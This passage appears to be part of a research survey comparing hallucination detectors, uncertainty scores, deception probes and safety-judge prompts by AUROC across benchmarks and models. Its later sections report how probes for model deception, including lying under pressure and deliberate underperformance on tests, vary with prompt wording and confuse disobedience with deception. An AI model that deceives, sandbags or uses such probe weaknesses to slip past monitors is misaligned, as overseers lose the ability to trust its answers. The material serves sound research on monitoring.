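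A developer who chose maximum sequence probability on Mistral and then switched to Llama-2-13B would have gotten an AUROC 0.06 lower than with the best uncertainty score and 0.12 lower than with counting tokens. AttentionScore would have been a safer choice on this dataset, because its AUROC was 0.03 below that of the top estimators on Mistral and the highest of the 46 on both Llama models.

Length predicts errors on RAGTruth partly because of the labelling rule. An answer counts as an error if it contains even one unsupported passage, and a longer answer has more places for one. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing such a passage, 19% of four-sentence answers would count as errors, but 64% of twenty-sentence answers would. The share of hallucinated answers in the actual Llama-2-13B data rose similarly, from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

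Several of the scores also grow with length by construction. Despite its name, maximum sequence probability is computed as a sum over the tokens of the answer:

score = −Σ log P(token l | prompt and earlier tokens)

Every token adds to the sum unless its probability is exactly 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 1.05, and 200 such tokens give 21.1. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it is the same in both cases. On Llama-2-13B's RAGTruth answers, maximum sequence probability scored 0.63 and perplexity 0.35, although both use the same token probabilities. Averaging removed the effect of answer length, which carried the useful information.

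AttentionScore is also a sum, taken over both the prompt and the answer. For each token, claim-conditioned probability computes how much of the probability of the likely alternatives belongs to those that keep the meaning rather than contradict it. It then multiplies these shares, so longer answers tend to look less certain under this score too.

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether the scores measured anything besides length by splitting each model's RAGTruth answers into five length groups and computing AUROC within each group. Token count's average AUROC dropped to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, as expected when the answers in a group are similar in length. On Mistral, maximum sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability still scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups, so they detected something that length did not. On both Llama models they fell to about chance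 or below. Most of their earlier performance on Llama therefore came from length, which explains why token count overtook them.

This account fits AttentionScore less well. On Llama-2-13B, its AUROC within the groups rose with length, from 0.50 to 0.77. If the score reflected only length, its AUROC would have stayed near chance in every group, so it seems to detect something else in long answers. The control does not identify what that is.

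The control is imperfect because answers within a group still differ somewhat in length, and other things vary with length, such as whether the task was a summary or a question. It also covers only RAGTruth, because too many answers on LongWiki and NonExistentRefusal reached the generation limit to allow a similar check. On LongWiki, 99.45% of Llama-2-13B's answers stopped at the 256-token cap, which explains why length did no better than chance there, with an AUROC of 0.50.

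### What stayed the same

The bottom of the ranking was more stable than the top. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an answer's average activation vector lies from the centre of the vectors in a training set, allowing for their spread. This score and a variant that subtracts the distance to ordinary web text were each among the worst five in 10 of the 12 dataset-model pairs, and a third score of this type was among the worst five in 7. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual, since the model produces it in the same way as any other answer.

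That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.23 and 0.33 on RAGTruth, well below chance. Hallucinated answers were usually closer to the centre than faithful ones. This may be because most RAGTruth answers contain a hallucination, so the typical answer is a hallucinated one. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on Llama-2-13B from 0.23 to 0.77, slightly better than token count. But a developer would need labelled data to know when to reverse it, because on NonExistentRefusal its AUROC was 0.18 for Llama-2-7B and 0.60 for Llama-2-13B.

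Claim-conditioned probability and a version of CoCoA built on maximum sequence probability best combined high average AUROC with stable rank. Neither ranked first in every case, and both had AUROCs of only about 0.5 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B.

Changing the judge model had little effect on the order. Agnimo and colleagues relabelled the HalluLens answers with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.906 to 0.995 across the nine task-model pairs. The orders were similar even for Mistral's LongWiki answers, which the two judges labelled the same way only 72% of the time. The top-ranked score can still change when the correlation over some 45 scores is high, because the correlation depends heavily on the large gaps between good and bad scores. The agreement also doesn't show that either judge is right, since the two could share the same mistakes.

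Changing the definition of an error had mixed effects on the ranking. On LongWiki, precision alone and recall alone put the estimators in similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.96. But when the pass mark for Llama-2-13B rose from 0.5 to 0.7, semantic entropy went from just behind maximum sequence probability (0.577 against 0.589) to well ahead of it (0.678 against 0.566). This reversal is based on very few good answers, since only 26 of the 1,999 passed at the higher mark.

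RAGTruth also distinguishes passages that contradict the source from passages that merely lack support in it. When any such passage made an answer count as an error, the AUROC rankings of the uncertainty scores were similar for the two kinds, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.93. Agnimo and colleagues then graded answers by the share of their tokens inside such passages, and ranked the scores by how much the remaining answers improved after discarding the most uncertain ones. The correlations became negative, from −0.12 to −0.56, meaning that scores that did well at discarding contradictions tended to do badly at discarding unsupported material.

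### Judge models and word overlap

Earlier studies had found that the measure of correctness can reorder detectors substantially. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared eight uncertainty scores under seven such measures, on four datasets and four models, and the order changed with the measure. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the change is easy to see on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to NQ-Open:

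| Score | AUROC, labels from word overlap | AUROC, labels from a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 |

Effective rank goes from first of these four to last, with the same answers and the same uncertainty scores. Only the labels differ.

The word-overlap measure here is ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference by their longest shared sequence of words. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", all of the reference appears in the reply, but only one of the reply's six words matches, so the combined score is 0.29. With the usual cut-off of 0.3, ROUGE-L labels this correct answer an error, while the bare reply "Paris" scores 1. Any uncertainty score that rises with length will then appear to detect an error when it flags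 the longer reply.

Santilli and colleagues prove that such shared biases distort AUROC, whereas labelling errors unrelated to the uncertainty score do not favour any method. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for the harmless case, in which each label flips at random with probability p:

noisy AUROC = (1 − 2p) · true AUROC + p

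When p = 0.1, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move closer to 0.5, but their order stays the same.

This explains most of the apparent conflict. Agnimo and colleagues replaced one judge model with another. If the judges' mistakes are mostly unrelated to length or to any other property that the scores share, the ranking should stay much the same even when many labels change. The earlier studies also compared judge models with word-overlap measures, whose mistakes depend strongly on length. Santilli and colleagues found that simple length baselines were competitive under word-overlap measures but ranked last under judge models, and that rankings were fairly stable across judge-based measures.

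Judge models also agreed best with human labels when Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, agreement with human labels on 200 answers was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. That sample exaggerates the gap because it deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed.

ROUGE-L can score long answers as wrong when they are right, and better labels remove this effect. On RAGTruth, where people marked the passages by hand, long answers did contain more errors, so length is a legitimate predictor and will remain one even with better labels. A developer in that situation should include token count in the comparison and check whether a detector that needs more compute beats it.

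Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the choice of a single judge can add a standard deviation of up to 0.04 to a method's measured AUROC, which is as large as many gaps between leading methods. The order of the 46 scores can still be stable if a strict or lenient judge moves most of them together, or if the changes occur mainly among near-ties. The choice of judge matters more to a developer choosing between the top two or three methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately under several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Four judges roughly halved the variation, and more than about ten calls brought little further benefit.

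## Sixteen hallucination detectors on Llama and Qwen models

Agnimo and colleagues used models from 2023. OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests 16 detectors on four newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The best detectors need training on labelled answers, and which one ranks first depends on the model.

Eight of OpenHalDet's 17 datasets are question answering. The rest cover answers from retrieved documents, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers. All detectors scored the same answers, and those that compare samples used the same five extra answers per question. Li and colleagues generated these extra answers at T = 1.0 with a top-p of 0.9, so the model sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities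 add up to at least 0.9. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with a single random seed.

### Five detectors on four models

SAPLMA is a small neural network that reads a model's activations and estimates whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained it on short statements about five topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a sixth.

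MIND is a similar network that was originally trained on automatically generated labels. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut off Wikipedia articles just before a name and let the model continue. If the right name did not appear, they counted the continuation as a hallucination. Li and colleagues trained MIND on their own labels instead, so their version differs from SAPLMA mainly in the size of the network and the way it combines activations.

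The semantic entropy probe (SEP) is a linear classifier. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict from the model's activations for one answer whether ten sampled answers would have high semantic entropy. Once trained, it doesn't need the samples.

In *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) present PRISM, a detector meant to work on topics it was not trained on. PRISM puts each statement into a prompt that asks whether the statement is correct, then trains a network on the resulting activations. For each of six topics, the researchers computed the direction from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones. Adding the question raised the average cosine similarity between topics' directions from 0.46 to 0.79.

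In self-evaluation, the monitored model grades its own answer as correct or incorrect. The method otherwise follows P(True) from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) and needs no training.

The table gives the average AUROC over the eight question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
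| PRISM | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| SEP | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |

Li and colleagues refitted SAPLMA, MIND, SEP and PRISM for every monitored model, so the table compares methods of building a detector. It does not show how an already fitted probe performs after the monitored model changes.

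The highest value in each column is also the highest among all 16 detectors, so PRISM ranks first in the first column, MIND in the second and fourth, and SAPLMA in the third. These five detectors form 10 pairs and the four models form 6, which gives 60 comparisons of how two detectors rank on two models. In 26 of them (43%), the detectors' order reverses from one model to the other. Weak detectors changed rank less. HaloScope, which looks for hallucinated answers in a low-dimensional projection of the activations, was among the three lowest results on all four models.

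Some of the changes at the top are too small to matter. PRISM leads SAPLMA and SEP by only 0.01 on Llama-3.1-8B. SAPLMA's lead on Qwen3-8B depends heavily on one dataset, HotpotQA, where it scored 0.953 and MIND scored 0.578. Apart from ties, the AUROCs on HotpotQA are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test set had as few as eight right and eight wrong answers. Without HotpotQA, SAPLMA's lead over MIND shrinks from 0.055 to 0.009, and self-evaluation drops from second to fourth of the five.

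The reversal between SAPLMA and MIND from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-14B looks more reliable. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA was 0.035 ahead and scored higher on five of the eight datasets. On Qwen3-14B, MIND was 0.043 ahead and scored higher on all eight. PRISM's decline is also large. A developer who chose it based on the Llama-3.1-8B results would get a score about 0.07 below that of the best detector on either Qwen model.

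Part of this may come from which layer each detector uses. On OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model with 32 layers, Azaria and Mitchell got an average accuracy of 64% from the last layer and 71% from the 20th. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) therefore includes versions of SAPLMA for the middle, upper-middle and final layers, and *LUMOS* (2026) uses whichever layer has the best AUROC on held-out data. OpenHalDet uses the last available layer by default. If the most useful layer is at a different depth in each model, this default will hurt a detector's results more on some models than on others.

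A detector's ranking also depends on its training data. In tests by Su and colleagues, SAPLMA did worse on all six models than a simple score, the highest token entropy in a sentence. But in OpenHalDet it is one of the best detectors, probably because it is trained there on answers from the same datasets as the test answers.

### Why SEP fell

SEP had the largest drop of the five, from 0.810 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.658 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.648 on Qwen3-8B. It did worse on Llama-3.2-3B than on Llama-3.1-8B for every question-answering dataset. MIND scored slightly higher on the smaller Llama model than on the larger one, so the smaller model's activations still contained useful information. SEP's score may have dropped because its linear classifier missed a pattern that a neural network can find, although SEP kept up with the neural networks on Llama-3.1-8B.

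A difference in training could also explain the drop. The appendix to OpenHalDet describes fitting SEP to correctness labels, but the paper's summary of methods lists semantic entropy as the training signal. On Llama-3.2-3B, SEP's AUROC was within 0.02 of semantic entropy's on six of the eight datasets, as one would expect if SEP was trained to predict semantic entropy. On Llama-3.1-8B, SEP scored far higher than semantic entropy (0.900 against 0.709 on TriviaQA), which is more consistent with training on correctness labels. These scores are the only evidence that the training signal differed between runs, but if it did, we can learn little about the two models from the drop.

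The training signal alone can change how detectors rank. Kossen and colleagues compared SEP with linear probes trained on correctness. When the training and test questions came from the same datasets, the average difference was at most 0.03 in either direction. On datasets left out of training, SEP was ahead by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model and answer length. OpenHalDet tests detectors on the datasets that supplied their training answers, so its scores don't measure how well SEP and PRISM transfer to new tasks, which both were designed to do.

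### Code, tool use and other languages

The detectors' ranking also changes between tasks when the monitored model stays the same. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B. The model writes Python functions for the code datasets, chooses a tool and writes the call for the agent dataset, and answers multiple-choice reading questions for the multilingual dataset. SAR measures the uncertainty of several sampled answers and gives more weight to answers that resemble the others.

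| Detector | Question answering | Code | Agent | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.784 | 0.655 | 0.880 | 0.751 |
| SAPLMA | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 |
| PRISM | 0.741 | 0.654 | 0.773 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | 0.712 | 0.544 | 0.658 | 0.791 |
| SAR | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.705 | 0.803 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.685 | 0.774 | 0.596 | 0.522 |
| Eigenscore | 0.645 | 0.774 | 0.654 | 0.667 |

MIND ranks first on question answering and tool use but falls well behind on code. Perplexity is close to chance on code but ranks second, behind SAR, on the multilingual questions. Self-evaluation ranks first on code but is almost no better than chance on the multilingual questions.

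Self-evaluation's first place on code is weak evidence, however, because it comes from averaging two datasets, one of which, HumanEval, had only 33 test answers. Self-evaluation scored 0.867 on HumanEval but 0.681 on the other, MBPP, where several detectors beat it. Eigenscore was more consistent, scoring 0.770 and 0.778. It also had the best code average on Llama-3.1-8B, but scored only 0.537 on Qwen3-14B. The best detector for code on one model may therefore not be the best on another.

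### Does more access help?

White-box detectors have the most information to work with. The table shows each family's average AUROC over all 17 datasets, with its best detector in brackets.

| Model | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 (0.719) | 0.678 (0.732) | 0.691 (0.784) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.661 (0.693) | 0.665 (0.684) | 0.659 (0.755) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.606 (0.625) | 0.646 (0.718) | 0.650 (0.757) |
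| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 (0.627) | 0.652 (0.706) | 0.658 (0.757) |

The best white-box detector beats every detector with less access by 0.04 to 0.06. But on average, grey-box and white-box detectors nearly tie on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, and the gap on Qwen3-14B is hardly larger. White-box detectors vary a great deal. On Llama-3.2-3B, MIND averages 0.755, but CCS, which looks for a direction in the activations that classifies a claim and its opposite consistently, averages only 0.567.

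Access to activations may not fully explain the higher ceiling. SAPLMA, MIND, SEP and PRISM learn from labelled answers, while none of the black-box or grey-box detectors in OpenHalDet does. A fairer test of access would also train a classifier on token probabilities with the same labels. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the activations and how much from the labels.

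In a rough comparison of two untrained detectors, access to the model's internal states brought no benefit. Lexical similarity needs only text and measures how much the words of the sampled answers overlap, while Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal states differ across those answers. Lexical similarity's average over the 17 datasets was at least as high as Eigenscore's on all four models (0.692 against 0.651 on Llama-3.2-3B).

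The number of labelled answers may also affect which kind of detector scores highest. To measure the computing resources the detectors use, Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. SAR averaged 0.848 in these small runs, while MIND averaged 0.629 and SAPLMA 0.583. In the full evaluation on the same four datasets, MIND and SAPLMA both averaged 0.725 and SAR 0.704. The small runs are noisy, with only about 20 test answers per dataset, but the change is large. About 60 training answers may be too few for the MIND and SAPLMA networks.

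Detectors trained on labels need less computation once they are trained. Two of them, SAPLMA and PRISM, took less than five seconds per 100 examples. Most detectors that compare samples took more than 430 seconds, mainly because they generate five extra answers for each example.

### Results for a 70B model

Li and colleagues also ran the detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, but only on seven datasets. Five of these are question-answering sets that the smaller models also answered, which allows a limited comparison. The table gives average AUROCs over those five.

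| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.823 |
| PRISM | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.817 |
| SAPLMA | 0.779 | 0.848 | 0.798 |
| SEP | 0.674 | 0.847 | 0.780 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.748 |

MIND ranks first on the smallest and largest models but fourth on the 8B model. Its AUROC hardly changes, but its rank drops on the 8B model because the other trained detectors do much better there. The rankings show no steady trend with size that a developer could use to predict the order on a larger model. Only self-evaluation improves noticeably with each increase in size; Kadavath and colleagues also found that larger models judge their own answers better. But the three Llama models come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

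### Error bars, labels and fixed settings

OpenHalDet reports confidence intervals for only ten detectors on seven datasets, all with Llama-3.2-3B. The intervals show that some gaps between detectors are probably real and others could easily be chance. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test answers, MIND's 95% interval (0.846 to 0.876) lies just above SAPLMA's (0.809 to 0.845). On HumanEval, MIND's interval runs from 0.448 to 0.865. Li and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling test answers, without generating new answers or retraining the detectors. Because they used only one random seed, the benchmark can't show how much the ranking would change if a developer repeated the whole process.

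The labels also come from a single model, GPT-4o-mini. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured variation between judges as large as many of the gaps between PRISM, SAPLMA and MIND. GPT-4o-mini labelled the code by reading it, although both code datasets include tests that could have checked whether the programs worked.

Li and colleagues also used the test set to choose the direction of each detector's score, so none of their AUROCs is below 0.5 and readers can't tell which detectors ranked answers in the wrong order. Under this rule, LUQ would have scored 0.63 on RAGTruth in the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues, instead of 0.37. Because the rule raises the AUROCs of weak detectors, it probably also narrows the gaps between the family averages.

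OpenHalDet makes the comparison between detectors fairer by keeping the answers, prompts and sampling settings the same, but this means it can't show how the ranking depends on those choices. For example, if the extra samples were drawn at T = 0.1 instead of 1.0, SAR and lexical similarity might perform worse relative to SAPLMA, which does not use samples, just as the sample-based scores did relative to P(False) on Mistral-7B.

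## Prompt wording, deception probes and hallucination labels

OpenHalDet used one set of prompts for all its detectors, and different prompts could have changed the comparison. Many detectors have their own prompt, either as instructions to a judge model or as part of a probe's training data, and rewording it produces a different detector. Rewording the monitored model's prompt can also change which of its answers are wrong, and therefore the labels researchers use to rank the detectors.

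### Training a probe on pairs of instructions

A deception probe should catch a model that misleads someone deliberately, as opposed to one that makes a mistake. Labelled examples of deliberate deception are scarce, so instruction-pair probes learn from the model's activations under contrasting instructions instead. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, follow a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues:

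1. Take a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply in two conversations. In one, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person. In the other, it tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person.
3. Record the activations at one layer for each token of the reply, except the last five. After "The blue whale is the", the reply could still turn out true or false, so the difference between the two recordings comes from the system prompt.
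4. Repeat this for about 200 statements, then fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations which system prompt the model had.
5. To score a new answer, average over its tokens, again without the last five. A high score means that the activations resemble those under the dishonest prompt.

The training data contains no examples of a model choosing to lie. The developer assumes that the same difference will appear when a model deceives someone without being told to pretend.

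Besides the pair of prompts, the developer must choose the statements, the tokens and the layer. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of these choices on Gemma 2 9B, then used an analysis of variance to find out how much each choice mattered. The share that a choice explains is

share explained = variation in AUROC between the averages of its options / total variation in AUROC

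If every probe with one prompt pair scored 0.8 and every probe with another scored 0.6, regardless of layer, the prompt pair would explain 100% of the variance in scores.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how different the options were. The Gemma analysis covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, and including very early layers would probably have given layer choice a larger share. The prompts varied much more. Of the 57 pairs, 16 target particular types of deception, 34 rephrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and 7 are controls for harmless behaviour such as joking. Even so, the result replicated on a much larger model from another company. Two studies that test "an instruction-pair probe" with different prompts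 may be testing detectors of very different quality.

### One probe or a different one for each kind of deception

The best prompt pair also depended on the test. Natarajan and colleagues scored the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2 9B. Several come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. For five of the ten datasets, the table compares the default pair from 2025 with the best of the 16 pairs that target a type of deception.

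| Dataset | Default pair | Best of 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best prompt pair for known facts contrasts telling an inconvenient truth with giving a more convenient answer. For deliberate underperformance, prompts about concealment worked best. A single probe for all ten datasets had a mean AUROC of only 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues chose it using 150 held-out answers from three of the datasets. The default pair was almost perfect on one of these three, the last dataset in the table, so the harder cases had little influence on the choice.

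The mean of 0.797 is an optimistic estimate of what a developer could achieve, because each winning probe was chosen on the same answers used to measure its AUROC. Chance has probably raised the highest of 16 noisy scores. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.70 on that dataset and their errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.82. The real bias is probably smaller, since most of the datasets are larger and the probes make many of the same errors.

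Natarajan and colleagues checked how far chance could explain the winners by randomly splitting each dataset in half ten times. The probe that came first on one half also came first on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% for a random choice among 16. It was in the top three in 67% of cases, and the mean rank correlation between the halves was 0.69. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the winners, but more than half the time another probe did better on the other half. The correlation varied widely between datasets, from 0.99 on one where the model was instructed to deceive to 0.20 on one where it doubled down on a lie. Because these results compare only ranks, they don't show how much of the gain from 0.689 to 0.797 would remain on the second half.

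A developer also has to choose a probe before seeing labelled deception from the deployment. Natarajan and colleagues respond to this objection with 16 synthetic datasets, one for each type of deception, made by prompting a model to show or avoid that behaviour. The probe for the matching type beat the default probe on 12 datasets, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 4% of the time if each comparison were a coin toss. The matching probe was among the three best on eight datasets, compared with about three expected from picking one of the 16 probes at random.

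This moderately supports choosing a probe by the kind of deception that worries the developer. But the test was fairly easy, because the model was again following instructions to deceive, although they were worded differently from the training prompts. Many of the other probes also did well on the evasion, hoax and forgery datasets. Six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so picking the wrong one of these six would often make little difference.

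### Deception or disobedience

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the prompt matters so much because these probes detect an intention to deceive. Another explanation is that the probes partly detect disobedience. The training reply is true in both conversations, so it obeys the honest prompt but disobeys the dishonest one. A probe trained on this contrast may flag honest answers that disobey the model's instructions.

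One of their examples fits this explanation. The system prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, even by leaving things out. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on overt lies classed it as honest. The default probe's AUROC of 0.374 on known facts also fits, because the model's honest answers there come despite pressure to lie. A developer with labels showing that deceptive answers tend to score lower than honest ones could reverse the scores and get 0.626, most of the way to the best pair's 0.697.

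von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of confusion directly. They asked models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant. In the first test, each answer stayed with the system prompt that produced it, so a probe could separate true from false by recognising the persona prompt alone. In the second, they placed both the true and the false answer under the same persona prompt.

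The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for probes from earlier work, including one that von Klinski and colleagues adapted to chat. The probes differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Instruction pairs, direction found without labels | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
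| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instruction pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |

Of the 36 pairs of probes, 13 change order between the two tests, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.28. The role-play probe scores highest on the first test but 0.08 below the best of these probes on the second. The probe trained on replies to a shared prompt hardly changes, as expected, because its training data gave it no chance to use the system prompt as a shortcut. The second test is artificial because the model would not normally give the true answer in that persona. But a deployed monitor often has to compare answers given under one system prompt,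 and the first test does not measure that.

To test for disobedience, von Klinski and colleagues gave the model a sum and told it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke this formatting rule, while the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5. The exception, the last probe in the table, scored 0.956 here but only 0.196 in the first persona test. The logistic regression on instruction pairs scored 0.170, so it usually rated the true but disobedient answer as more deceptive.

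They then trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give wrong answers, so that obedience was no longer correlated with truth. It scored 0.980 and 0.976 in the two persona tests. But disobedience can't fully explain the failures. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers shared a persona prompt.

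### Rewording a safety judge

When a judge model returns only a verdict, its prompt does the job of a threshold, and a stricter wording flags more items.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and used each to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Much of this variation came from small differences in wording. The judge flagged 13.3% of the answers with a prompt addressed to "an expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% with one addressed to "a seasoned content safety specialist", although both prompts required the same claim-by-claim analysis.

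Copyright requests produced most of the disagreement. The rate for these requests moved by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for cybercrime and 4.3 for chemical and biological requests. A monitor for dangerous misuse may therefore be less sensitive to wording than the overall figures suggest. Zhang had no human labels, so could not tell whether the stricter prompts caught more harm or raised more false alarms. Zhang also ranked the six models by safety, but did not rank detectors. The model rankings from different prompts had a mean τ of 0.89.

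Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, compared five judges that read records of an agent's actions together with a written safety policy. Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators checked each rewrite. Even at temperature 0, the judges sometimes changed their verdict on an identical prompt, so the researchers subtracted the rate of these changes from the rate of verdict changes after rewriting.

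| Judge | Changed on identical rerun | Extra changes after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

The models' order depends on which kind of instability is counted. GPT-5.4-mini was less sensitive to rewriting than Claude Haiku, but its two columns add up to about 7.9%, compared with 4.3% for Claude Haiku. A developer who needs repeatable verdicts would prefer Claude Haiku. Gemini's figure excludes replies the researchers could not parse, and counting those as changed verdicts would raise it to 26.6%.

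The judges' ranking also changed with the policy. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra changes under the first policy and the most under a second policy. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge, had no extra changes under the first policy. A judge that called everything unsafe would be perfectly stable, so these stability rankings don't show which judge is most accurate.

A larger comparison confirms that this sensitivity differs between judges. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 general-purpose judges, partly by asking whether a statement was "factually correct" and whether it was "accurate". On average, a judge's agreement with itself was 5.7 percentage points lower across the two wordings than across repeats of the same prompt. The difference ranged from 1.2 to 14.0 points among the 24 judges consistent enough to measure. Bellibatlu and colleagues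 warn that a judge that often contradicts itself on repeated prompts can look insensitive to wording, because its agreement is already low.

These three results show that when judges are compared using only one prompt, a stricter judge can look more skilled. If a new wording makes one judge stricter and leaves another unchanged, the first may overtake the second in true-positive rate even though neither has become better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. None of the results shows how many bad items each judge would catch under each wording at a fixed false-positive rate.

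### Prompt multiplicity

Changing the monitored model's prompt can affect every detector at once. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) uses the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where equivalent prompts change a model's answers to individual questions but leave its overall accuracy about the same. For example, if a model answers questions 1 to 35 of 100 correctly with one prompt and questions 21 to 55 with another, its accuracy is 35% both times, but 40 questions have changed between right and wrong.

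Their main measure is ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different answers:

ambiguity = (questions with more than one answer across prompts) / (all questions)

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For most benchmarks, they kept the wording and shuffled either the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt. They paraphrased the text only when they could do neither. The table shows two models with nearly the same accuracy on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, across 20 orderings of the answer options.

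| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31.0% |

Across all 16 models, ambiguity ranged from 31% to 70% on Med-HALT and from 14% to 23% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Ambiguity overstates how many labels change, because a model that switches from one wrong option to another is still wrong. It also rises as researchers try more prompts, since one different answer makes a question ambiguous. A second, less strict measure is self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer. A question with the same answer under 19 of 20 prompts scores about 0.9. Ganesh and colleagues treat an answer as stable at 0.8 or above.

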